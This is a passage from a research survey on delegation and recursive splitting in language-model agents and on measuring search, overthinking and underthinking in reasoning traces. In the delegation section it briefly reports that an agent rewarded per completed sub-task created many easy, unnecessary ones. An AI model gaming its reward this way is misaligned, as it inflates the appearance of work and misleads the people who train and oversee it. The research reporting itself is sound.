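On the first two tasks, many inputs were too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Storing the text outside the context and searching it with code accounted for most of the gain, and delegation added only about 3 or 4 points. Delegation mattered more on the last two tasks, where almost every entry affects the answer. Those inputs fit within GPT-5's limit, so making room for the text can't fully explain the gain. One level of calls cost an average of 43 cents per OOLONG question, compared with 14 cents for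 GPT-5 alone.

Deeper delegation didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder scored 48% on OOLONG with one level of calls but only 26% with two. It often made programming errors, and with more levels these errors also affected the calls further down.

The choice of split mattered a great deal on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent parts. The recursive system raised GPT-5.2's score from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics. Adding hints on how to decompose the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. The computer science score likewise fell from 40.4% to 11.0%, then rose to 46.0% with hints. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the parts but often failed to find a workable split.

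*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of these tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, using 20 samples per condition and one run each. Both models always found a single phrase hidden in a long text when they read it directly. With one level of calls, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% and its time per question rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds. With two levels, its accuracy was 70% and its time was 345 seconds. Kimi K2 already scored 86.6% on OOLONG without splitting the problem, and splitting lowered its score to 60.0%.

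DeepSeek's OOLONG score rose from zero to 42.1% with one level of calls, but the gain probably overstates the benefit of splitting. Wang explains in an appendix that the model had found the answers without splitting the problem, but scored zero because it wrote long explanations in the wrong format.

### Delegating to other agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by searching the web or running code. It can delegate a sub-task to another agent, which may be a copy of itself. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to delegate. In one test, the model had to craft items from ingredients that it might have to craft first. The delegating agent and a single agent were both trained only on medium tasks, and both had enough context for all the test tasks. Times are averages over the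 tasks that both agents solved.

| Difficulty | Single agent | Delegating agent | Time, single | Time, delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 100% | 6.6 s | 8.8 s |
| Medium | 87% | 98% | 38.1 s | 20.9 s |
| Hard | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |

Some of the clearest evidence that splitting helps more on long tasks than on short ones comes from a comparison that keeps the model and the rules the same. Delegation saved time on the longer tasks even though it used more steps in total (694 compared with 252 on hard tasks), because 84% of the sub-tasks ran in parallel. On web research questions, each sub-task usually depended on the one before, and fewer than 2% ran in parallel. Delegation raised success on 50 of these questions from 24% to 40% but took about 18 times as long.

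Extra computation explains some of the reported advantages of multi-agent systems. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens. On questions that require linking several facts, a single agent did as well or better. They argue on theoretical grounds that a message between agents can lose information about the original problem but can't add any. They assume that a single agent makes perfect use of its context, which becomes less realistic as the context grows.

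Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using matched amounts of computation. The largest relative gain over a single agent was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where a coordinating agent could divide up the work. On a planning game in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a task. That threshold is a rough guide, since their statistical model explained less than half of the variation in performance.

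By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Checking is difficult when a model invents its own sub-tasks, because no answer key exists for them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes training a model to write scoring criteria for its sub-tasks as well as to solve them. The trained model outscored other delegating agents by an average of 5.38 points in one simulated environment and 13.14 in another.

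### When to split a problem

Splitting is worth trying when a task is too long to do reliably in one attempt and its parts need only short answers from each other. A 300-page file in which every entry needs a label is a good candidate, because each section can return a small table of counts. A short story is a poor candidate, because a change to the opening can affect every later scene. Splitting is especially suitable when a program can check the parts, and it can also save time when the parts are independent.

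It makes sense to try the whole task before splitting it. ADaPT, a 2024 method, splits a task only after the model has failed to carry it out.

A log of the calls can show some signs of needless splitting. A sub-task may restate almost the entire problem or consist of a single multiplication. Later calls may keep verifying answers that earlier ones have already settled. In one of Wang's tests, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on a counting question in this way. The number of calls can also rise without any gain in accuracy. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to warn Qwen3-Coder against excessive delegation because it would otherwise make thousands of calls on basic tasks. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded an agent for the number of sub-tasks it completed, it created many easy, unnecessary ones.

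Splitting a problem in the wrong place often leaves a sub-task without information it needs. Wang asked DeepSeek for "magic numbers" hidden in a text, and after two levels of delegation it answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Another sign of a bad split is that one part fails on every attempt while the others succeed, as when a model tries to make 24 from 8 × 3 but no pair of the given numbers makes 8.

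A user can test a split directly by giving the model the correct answer to every part of a few solved problems and letting it combine them. If the final answers are right, the errors come from solving the parts, and voting or better checks may help. If they are wrong, as with the $21 museum trip, the model needs a different split or a better way of combining the parts.

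## Measuring the search in a reasoning trace

The length of a reasoning trace doesn't show how much searching it contains. To find out, a researcher can turn the trace into a tree and count its parts, or cut the trace short at different points and test whether the model can already answer. Both methods need the full trace, so they don't work on models that show only a summary.

### From text to tree

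The procedure has four stages:

1. Cut the trace into steps. Researchers usually cut at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, also cut at paragraph breaks and merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it.
2. Link each step to the earlier step it continues. A new attempt belongs under the state it started from, not under the dead end that came just before it in the text.
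3. Mark the branches that the model abandoned.
4. Check a sample by hand. The people checking should link and mark the steps before they see the automatic labels.

A language model usually does the linking and marking. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) has Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw the whole graph in one request, with successful steps in blue and failed attempts in pink. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer procedure called LCoT2Tree. DeepSeek-V3 first writes a numbered outline of the solution. A program then splits the trace at words such as "Wait", and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to the outline and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A piece starts a new branch if it goes no further in the outline than the previous piece.

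Researchers have also extracted trees from reasoning about board games. For Go problems, *TsuGO* (2026) runs several extractors in parallel, filters their trees by structural rules and compares them with each other. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), a study of four-in-a-row, uses human-annotated traces to improve the extraction prompt.

### Five measures on one trace

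Suppose a model has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 and writes this trace:

1. 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13.
2. 6 + 9 = 15, leaving 13 and 15.
3. 15 + 13 = 28, which is too high.
4. Back to the start: 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19.
5. 19 + 13 = 32, leaving 4 and 32, which looks too high.
6. Back to 19: 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4 and 6.
7. 6 × 4 = 24.
8. Check: 9 + 10 − 13 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24, and each number appears once.

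In the tree, steps 1 and 4 both branch from the original four numbers, and steps 5 and 6 both branch from step 4.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of steps on the longest path down from the problem | 4 (steps 4, 6, 7 and 8) |
| Breadth | Largest number of steps at the same depth | 3 (steps 2, 5 and 6) |
| Returns | Number of times the model backtracks | 2 (before steps 4 and 6) |
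| Review share | Share of the text that checks or restates earlier work without advancing it | About 20% (step 8) |
| Failed-step fraction | Share of steps in abandoned branches | 4/8 (steps 1, 2, 3 and 5) |

The values depend on how one counts. The review share is about 20% by characters, as Feng and colleagues measure it, but 1/8 by steps. Their graphs also have a node for the problem and one for the final answer, and counting those would lower the failed-step fraction to 4/10.

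Feng and colleagues stress that "failed" in their graphs means only that the model abandoned the attempt, so a failed step isn't necessarily wrong. All the arithmetic in this trace is correct, and step 1 could still have led to a solution. Conversely, if a model follows a bad approach straight to a wrong answer, its trace has a failed-step fraction of zero.

### Checking the tree with a program

On this puzzle, a program can find out which abandoned states were dead ends by trying every remaining combination. The model gave up on step 1 too early, since 6, 9 and 13 can still make 24, but it was right to drop step 5, since 4 and 32 can't. A language model labeling the trace would have to solve these smaller puzzles itself to tell which states were dead ends.

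Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, used Qwen3.8-27B to label what each step in a trace does, such as deriving a result, checking one or rejecting a branch. A program then built the search tree and tested whether each abandoned branch could still have succeeded. They applied this to Qwen3-8B's traces on the game of 24, logic puzzles and planning problems. A simpler method had flagged steps as premature because they contained words like "Alternatively", but about half of those steps left branches that could no longer succeed. Counting such words therefore can't distinguish underthinking from sensible backtracking.

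The program still depends on the model's labels. These matched reference labels at least 89% of the time on every task, but the researchers had also used the reference traces to develop the method, so accuracy on new traces may be lower. Four experts reviewed a sample of the flagged steps and confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions and 77% of the cases in which the model kept searching after finding a correct solution, but only 32% of the premature switches. One possible reason for the low rate on premature switches is that an exact test of a branch gives the wrong result if the labels put a step in the wrong place.

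Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly on grid puzzles. A program checks claims about the grid against the puzzle's rules and solution, while a language model decides which earlier claims each one follows from. When they inspected 200 of these inferences, 151 were fully correct (75.5%, with an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points either way), and most of the others lacked a premise.

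Both methods need exact rules. For a proof in ordinary prose, no program can determine whether an abandoned idea would have worked, so the marking depends entirely on the judgment of a model or a person.

### Truncation probing

*Truncation probing* measures when the trace first contains enough for a correct answer, and it doesn't require a tree. The researcher cuts the trace after each step, ends the thinking section there and samples several answers from the model. The fraction that are correct is the accuracy at that cut. The result is the earliest cut at which accuracy reaches its peak.

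Suppose a researcher samples eight answers at each cut of the trace above, with these invented results:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Accuracy peaks after step 6, when only 4 and 6 are left, so the last two steps don't improve it. The four abandoned steps all come before the peak, so truncation probing would not count them as wasted effort. The failed-step fraction would not count the unnecessary check at the end. The cut at zero measures how often the model can answer without any of the trace.

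A simpler rule takes one answer per cut and stops at the first correct one. In this example, at least one of the cuts after steps 1 to 5 would produce a correct answer by chance about 78% of the time, so the rule would usually stop too early. Zhai and colleagues use this rule, and *TRACES* (2026) reports that answers sometimes change after the first correct one. *Settle* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which looks for the first correct answer that is followed only by correct answers. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) samples 16 answers at each step. This gives a more reliable estimate, but a trace on a hard problem can have hundreds of steps and so require thousands of samples.

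The result also depends on which model answers. Zhai and colleagues had each model complete its own truncated traces, then had GPT-4o-mini complete the same traces. On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B could do without the last 91% of the steps in its traces on average, but GPT-4o-mini could do without only the last 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be solving the problem again after the cut, since it is much stronger at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini.

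Zhai and colleagues also describe a test that deletes one step and keeps the rest, to see whether that step was necessary. The test can miss necessary work that appears twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other.

Truncation probing requires a known correct answer, so it is mainly useful for studying finished traces. Agreement between the sampled answers is a poor substitute for a known answer. Feng and colleagues found that answers converged as traces went on, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

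### Failed steps and accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested whether length, review share or the failed-step fraction best predicts a correct answer. They used ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions 16 times each, producing about 8,000 traces per model.

They compared traces only with others for the same question. Otherwise, differences in difficulty can produce a misleading correlation between the failed-step fraction and correctness. Suppose every trace on an easy question has a failed-step fraction of 10% and a 90% chance of being right, while every trace on a hard question has a fraction of 50% and a 30% chance. Across both questions, traces with the lower fraction are right three times as often. But the fraction can't help choose between two traces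 on the same question, because it is the same for both.

To remove this effect, Feng and colleagues subtracted the question's average from each trace's measure and correctness score, then correlated the differences. They excluded questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

For most models, shorter traces were more often correct, as Hassid and colleagues also found. Less review was also associated with higher accuracy, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. A lower failed-step fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. In mathematics, the relationships were most consistent on the harder questions.

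They next used the measures to choose among 64 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2025, choosing the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice. This method also helped every model on the science questions, and overall it worked better than choosing by length or review share.

Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but selecting traces doesn't change them. A trace may have few failed steps because the model understood the problem from the start, which would also explain the correct answer.

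Their other experiment gives better causal evidence. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each one just after an abandoned branch, and had the model generate eight continuations from that point. They then repeated this with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

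| Model | Branch | Kept | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing an abandoned branch from a trace raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, so the text of a failed attempt apparently continues to influence what the model writes after leaving it. However, all the original traces had ended in wrong answers, so their abandoned branches were probably unusually harmful. In a trace that succeeds, a failed branch may help by ruling out an option, and removing it could make the model try that option again.

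### Predicting accuracy from the shape of a tree

Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a trace's tree whether its answer was correct. For each of five models and four sets of questions, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect traces, so guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over the question sets, predictions from length alone were right 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the model, while predictions from the tree were right 71% to 77% of the time. The tree's advantage over length was almost zero for DeepSeek-R1 on programming but 15 percentage points for Grok 3 mini on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects.

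Some of this gain comes from things other than the shape of the tree. The tree data included a running token count, and the tree classifier was a neural network, while the length classifier was much simpler. Jiang and colleagues also pooled traces from different questions. The trees were enough to distinguish mathematics questions from science questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for length, so the tree classifier may partly have learned to recognize the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong.

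They also identified four patterns in the parts of each tree that most influenced the prediction of a wrong answer. Two involve too much branching or repetition: many explorations or checks from one point, and repeated thoughts about the same step. The other two involve too little: a nearly straight path to a late step, and a jump over several steps at once.

This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' results. Committing to one approach keeps the failed-step fraction low and works well when the approach is sound, but a model that never branches can't recover from an unsound one. A low failed-step fraction is therefore a useful sign in a finished trace but a risky target, because a model could reach it by never abandoning its first approach.

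Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, built trees from DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's reasoning traces on coding tasks. Larger trees were generally associated with more errors. When the models translated programs into another language, deep trees were associated with better results than heavily branched ones. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict results from tree shape and text features such as length and variety of vocabulary. They trained the classifiers on tasks with one program and also tested them on tasks that chained two or three programs together.

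The classifier's accuracies of 65% to 89% are less impressive than they look, because always predicting the more common outcome should do better on some tasks. On tasks that asked for a program's output, R1 was right 94% of the time, so always predicting "correct" should beat the classifier's 88%. On the hardest missing-code tasks, QwQ was right only 9% of the time, so always predicting "incorrect" should be about 91% accurate, compared with 71% for the classifier. The classifier's clearest success was on single-program versions of the missing-code tasks, where QwQ was right about half the time and the classifier was 79% accurate.

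Length is itself a strong predictor of whether a trace is correct. Using only length and task type, Li and colleagues could identify the incorrect trace in a pair of one correct and one incorrect trace about 86% of the time. Adding counts of specific failures from the trees improved this result more than adding five simpler signals, including repeated phrases and switch words.

Berdoz and colleagues tried to measure structure separately from length. Their efficiency score treats reasoning as a flow that starts at the claims without premises and divides equally among the claims that follow from each one. If a graph has V claims, the solution can be stated in C claims, and H is the entropy of the flow (a measure of how widely it spreads), the score is

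(ln V − H) / (ln V − ln C).

The score is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over all the claims and 1 when the flow is as concentrated as an even spread over C claims. On 85 solved instances of Tents, a puzzle about placing tents on a grid, the score had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05) and a moderate correlation with the share of correct claims (0.33). The graphs of ten failed attempts were on average 73% wider than those of 35 successful attempts on puzzles of the same sizes, and the first error in the failed attempts came about half as deep in the graph. Ten failures on one type of puzzle are too few to support a general rule.

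Predicting accuracy is most useful for choosing among attempts, but a majority vote may do that better. Jiang and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, choosing the attempt with the best tree score gave 66.0% accuracy, while an ordinary vote gave 80.4%. Weighting the votes by tree score raised this to 82.5%, but weighting didn't help QwQ-32B. Feng and colleagues did not compare their selection method with a vote. Trees are probably more useful for programming, where voting is difficult. On hard programming problems, choosing by tree score gave the same model 61.5%, compared with 56.9% for choosing the shortest attempt.

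### Errors in the labels

Feng and colleagues checked the review labels that Llama 4 Maverick produced for their study against their own labels on 30 traces. They labeled 64.0% of the characters as review, while the model labeled only 55.0%. The model mislabeled much more review as progress than progress as review, so the study's review shares are probably too low. The researchers also report that all of Claude's output for the graphs compiled without error, which shows that the format was valid but not that the links or failure marks were right.

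Marking one step wrongly changes the failed-step fraction more in a short trace than in a long one. The change is 12.5 percentage points in a trace of eight steps and 1.25 points in a trace of 80.

Different labeling models also give different values. When Berdoz and colleagues had six models extract claims from the same traces, average efficiency for Qwen3's traces ranged from 0.15 to 0.29. The paper reports 1.9% variation across extractors, which seems inconsistent with these figures. DeepSeek's traces still scored lowest with all six models. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than the values, and comparisons between traces should use the same labeling model and prompt.

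Labeling errors that depend on whether the trace's final answer is correct are more serious than random ones. A labeling model that can solve the problem may mark a step as failed because the step is wrong, even though the trace never abandoned it. The failed-step fraction would then predict accuracy partly because it reflects the labeling model's ability to solve the problem. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by withholding the correct answers and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the weakest at mathematics among the models in their selection test. A hand check should include both correct and incorrect traces and report the error rate for each, since a single average could hide this problem.

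## How searches go wrong and how it shows

A hard problem can produce a long trace that ends in a wrong answer even if the model searches well. The model may also have run out of tokens, or text from a failed branch may have influenced later steps. Other failures leave more specific signs, such as a correct solution halfway through a trace that ends with a different answer.

### Continuing after the answer

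Suppose a user asks for the date 1,000 days after January 1, 2026. A model works out September 27, 2028, recounts month by month and gets the same date. It then questions whether to include the first day, and recounts again. The sign of this failure is that the model keeps repeating an answer without any new information. One likely cause is training that rewards a correct final answer but doesn't penalize extra text.

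Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, measured how much of a model's reasoning comes after it first reaches its final answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (three trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a Llama Nemotron model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) on problems from MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 2025, OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics and science) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). After each step, they had the model give a trial answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the model, came after the first trial answer that matched the final one.

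An early match with the final answer doesn't prove that the model had settled on it. Suppose the trial answers after eight equal steps are 12, 18, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18 and 18. The first match with the final answer comes at step 2, so this method counts 75% of the trace as coming after the answer. But the answer stays at 18 only from step 5 onward, and only 37.5% of the trace comes after that step. The later point is a better measure of when the model settled. The method also counts traces whose final answer is wrong, where more reasoning might have been useful.

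In *Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking* (ACL 2026), Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues studied what models do with the extra text. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces from four open models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families into parts that each contain an answer, then graphed how each trace moved between answers. Two patterns were common. In the "Explorer" pattern, several different answers have a real chance of being correct, and the model may find the right one early but keeps trying others. In the "Late Landing" pattern, the reasoning converges, and the chance of being correct is concentrated in the final answer.

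Zhang and colleagues conclude that too much checking and exploration are the main causes of overthinking. Late Landing is weaker evidence of waste. If the right answer appears only at the end, the model may have needed the earlier attempts to find it, and stopping early would miss it. In an Explorer trace, stopping early could save a lot of text if there is a way to identify the right answer among the candidates.

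The earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025), also compared 14 models' answers with and without thinking. On simple questions, thinking took five to twenty times as long and improved accuracy little or not at all. On the easiest set of arithmetic problems, for example, Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged 47 words without thinking and 320 with it, and its accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%.

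### When checking is useful insurance

Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as continuing to reason after the expected benefit falls below a chosen threshold. A user can set that threshold lower when a mistake would be serious, so the same recount may be wasteful for a quiz question but sensible for a legal deadline.

A check can also do harm. Let a be the model's accuracy before the check, r the share of wrong answers that the check corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The check then changes accuracy by

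(1 − a) × r − a × b.

Suppose a check corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 2% of right ones wrong. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, the check raises accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. If it starts at 98%, the same check lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points, because there are few wrong answers to correct. Checking is therefore most useful on problems the model often gets wrong.

Checks that repeat earlier work rarely change anything. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which models' reflection mostly confirmed the answer they already had. In the puzzle traces that Li and colleagues analyzed with ARBOR, rechecking a result when nothing had changed reversed the verdict less than 5% of the time. A different method is more likely to expose a mistake, so in the date example, counting backward from September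 27, 2028 is a better check than repeating the same additions.

An answer that looks stable may still be wrong, however. Min and colleagues tested what would happen if a model stopped as soon as three trial answers in a row agreed. On average, that answer was wrong 64% of the time, and in 55% of those wrong cases the full trace went on to reach the correct answer. Much of the text after a stable-looking answer was therefore still helping to solve the problem. A user can check whether the later text helps by cutting traces at that point on problems with known answers and comparing their accuracy with that of the full traces.

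### Leaving a correct answer for a wrong one

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish overthinking that only wastes text from overthinking that loses accuracy. They used truncation probing, which cuts the reasoning off at different points, to find the earliest point at which the model could give the correct answer. They call the text after that point *verbose overthinking* if the final answer is also correct and *harmful overthinking* if it is wrong.

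Most of their tests used questions about images, but they also tested two models on text alone:

| Model | Test | Final answer correct | Correct at some cut | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| Intern-S1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

These losses are probably overestimated, because one lucky guess at any cut counts as the model having had the correct answer. GPQA questions have four options, so ten independent random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps. Trial answers at neighboring cuts are far from independent, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

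Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main reason models reach a correct answer and then lose it. Lucky guesses should be more common when models choose from a list. But on the image questions, models lost the correct answer on 24% of the questions they had right at some point when they had to write their own answer, compared with 11% when they chose from a list. The questions without a list may also have been harder, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter.

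ARBOR gives stronger evidence because it looks for a complete correct solution that the model wrote in its trace. Li and colleagues found that between a sixth and a third of Qwen3-8B's failed traces contained one, depending on the type of puzzle. After writing it, the model usually went on to give a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. But most traces that kept searching after a correct solution still ended with a correct answer, so the extra searching usually only wasted text.

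To find out why models abandon correct answers, Caldarella and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last cut that gave the correct answer with the wrong ending in 4,842 traces about images. Most errors were misreadings of the image or faults in logic, and arithmetic slips were never the most common type. In one example, a model was asked which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first answered krill, which was correct, but later switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

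Experiments that force a model to keep going give more direct evidence that extra reasoning can lower accuracy. When Ghosal and colleagues did this in 2025, a small model's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic eventually fell by 17 percentage points. The problems and model were the same, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Hassid and colleagues' comparison of short and long attempts is weaker evidence of harm, since an attempt may be long because it started badly.

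The best way to measure this failure is to sample several answers at each point where the trace is cut. If seven of eight are correct in the middle of the trace and one of eight at the end, the model has lost an answer it could reliably give. If no cut produces more than one or two correct answers, the problem is probably hard for the model. Wasted text has to be counted separately, because shorter traces don't always lose fewer correct answers. One stopping rule that Caldarella and colleagues tried reduced the average trace from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but the share of questions on which the model lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 14.1%.

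### Switching too early

Underthinking shows up as a series of short attempts that stop before reaching a result. In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a model might write 10 − 4 = 6 and then start again with 4 + 9. The error is more serious if the model wrongly writes that the remaining numbers, 6, 9 and 13, can't make 24, because it then has a false reason not to return to that branch.

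Yue Wang and colleagues studied this failure in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, the study measured underthinking as the share of a trace's tokens that come after the model abandons its first correct step. If the model abandons a correct start 1,000 tokens into a 5,000-token trace, the share is 80%. The study also counted words that signal a switch.

A high share shows that the model dropped a good lead and then wrote a great deal more. Following that lead might not have solved the problem, since a correct first step may leave the hardest part undone. Somebody also has to judge which step was the first correct one. The word count is less reliable because it also flags sensible backtracking.

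A more direct test is to return to the abandoned state and sample several continuations from it. If many reach the correct answer, the model switched too early. If almost none do, either the model was right to leave or the branch was too hard for it. On small puzzles, a program can distinguish these two cases by checking whether the branch contains a solution.

### How small lapses add up

Even if a model gives each branch enough time, it may skip some branches and repeat others. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a search as systematic if each step follows the rules of the problem, the search reaches a solution, and each state it visits helps find a solution or rule out an alternative.

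They then calculate what happens when a model occasionally overlooks a branch. Take a search tree in which each choice has two options, and suppose the model has enough tokens to search all of it. If q is the chance that the model keeps the branch it needs at each level, d is the depth of the tree and m is the number of solutions, the chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m.

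The table shows the result for a model that keeps the right branch 98% of the time.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 14% | 77% |
| 200 | 2% | 17% |

With ten solutions, the model succeeds almost every time up to a depth of 50, and then its success rate drops quickly, although its rate of lapses never changes. A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions would not reveal this weakness. The formula also assumes that the solutions are independent. In a real tree, several solutions often share their first few branches, so one early lapse can lose them all, and the true success rate would be lower.

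Lu and colleagues tested this by asking six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items. The letters A, A, B and C, for example, have 12. All six models listed a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. The test measures thoroughness well because the full list is known, but longer lists take more tokens to write, which may explain part of the decline. Newer models have since replaced all six. Most tasks need only one solution, so missing some of the others may do no harm.

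In the traces, some models broke the rules of the game of 24 by using a number twice, or returned to the wrong state after a dead end. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, once with the terms in a different order. Another model switched back and forth between two ideas about 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

Repetition can be hard to spot because the wording changes. In an ARBOR trace with the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, Qwen3-8B rejected (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30. Three steps later it tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which is the same calculation. The best way to measure a search is therefore to list the states the model visited in a standard form and compare them with all the possible states. For the game of 24, this would show how many possible first moves the model tried, how many it tried twice and how many it missed.

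### What each kind of error costs

ARBOR's search tree records earlier states, so its program can link an error to the earlier state that makes it an error. For example, if a step is wrong because it reuses a number, the program can link it to the step that first used that number.

Li and colleagues defined 11 types of failure in this way and measured their costs in Qwen3-8B's traces. The table shows six of them. "Tokens affected" is the median share of a trace that results from the error, such as the text between leaving a branch and returning to it. An odds ratio of 2 means that traces with the failure have twice the odds of ending in a wrong answer as traces of the same length on the same task without it.

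| Failure | What the model does | Tokens affected | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated derivation | Works out a result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| False rejection | Rejects such a branch for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records the wrong outcome of a check | 0.4% | 1.70 |
| Infeasible derivation | Writes a result that its earlier results don't allow | 2.6% | 2.90 |
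| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that contradicts its own results or the task | 4.9% | 10.12 |

Switching too early mostly wasted tokens, because the model usually reached the answer by another route or came back to the branch. Depending on the task, it came back to between 20% and 70% of the branches it had merely abandoned, but to only about 5% of those it had wrongly rejected. The estimate of wasted tokens is an upper limit, because some of the text written elsewhere was useful. It is also uncertain, because experts confirmed only a minority of the premature switches. With a tighter token budget, the model could more often run out of tokens before reaching the answer.

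Unsupported steps lowered accuracy more. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the infeasible derivations on every task, and most wrong answers depended on at least one. The very high ratio for premature finalization is less surprising, because a model that commits to an impossible answer can only reach a correct one by changing it later.

The typical failure also depended on the task. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, traces followed long chains of deduction, and those that failed usually ran out of tokens. On the game of 24, traces tried many short alternatives, and those that failed usually contained a correct answer but ended with one based on an invalid step. On planning problems, invalid steps passed the model's checks and became part of the final plan. A user who looks only for repeated text would miss the last two kinds of failure.

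Larger models made only some of these errors less often. False rejections and infeasible derivations were less frequent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 than in the 1.7-billion version, but it abandoned promising branches just as often, and the 32-billion version was no better at this. All the results come from the Qwen3 family, so they may not hold for other models.

### Announcing exploration without doing it

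A model may write in its trace that it will try something different, then make an attempt that is almost the same as the last. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, a study of how models choose experiments. They gave five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, tasks such as improving a protein or finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. In each round, the model saw all earlier results and chose the next batch of experiments. The outcomes came from seven existing datasets, so the researchers could compare the models with standard statistical methods on the same tasks.

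Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning traces. Another model read each trace and rated how strongly the trace expressed an intention to explore. Akke and colleagues compared these ratings with three measures of the model's choices: how rare they were, how many components differed from earlier experiments, and how much of the range of options they covered for the first time. They also adjusted for the round, because new options are easier to find in early rounds.

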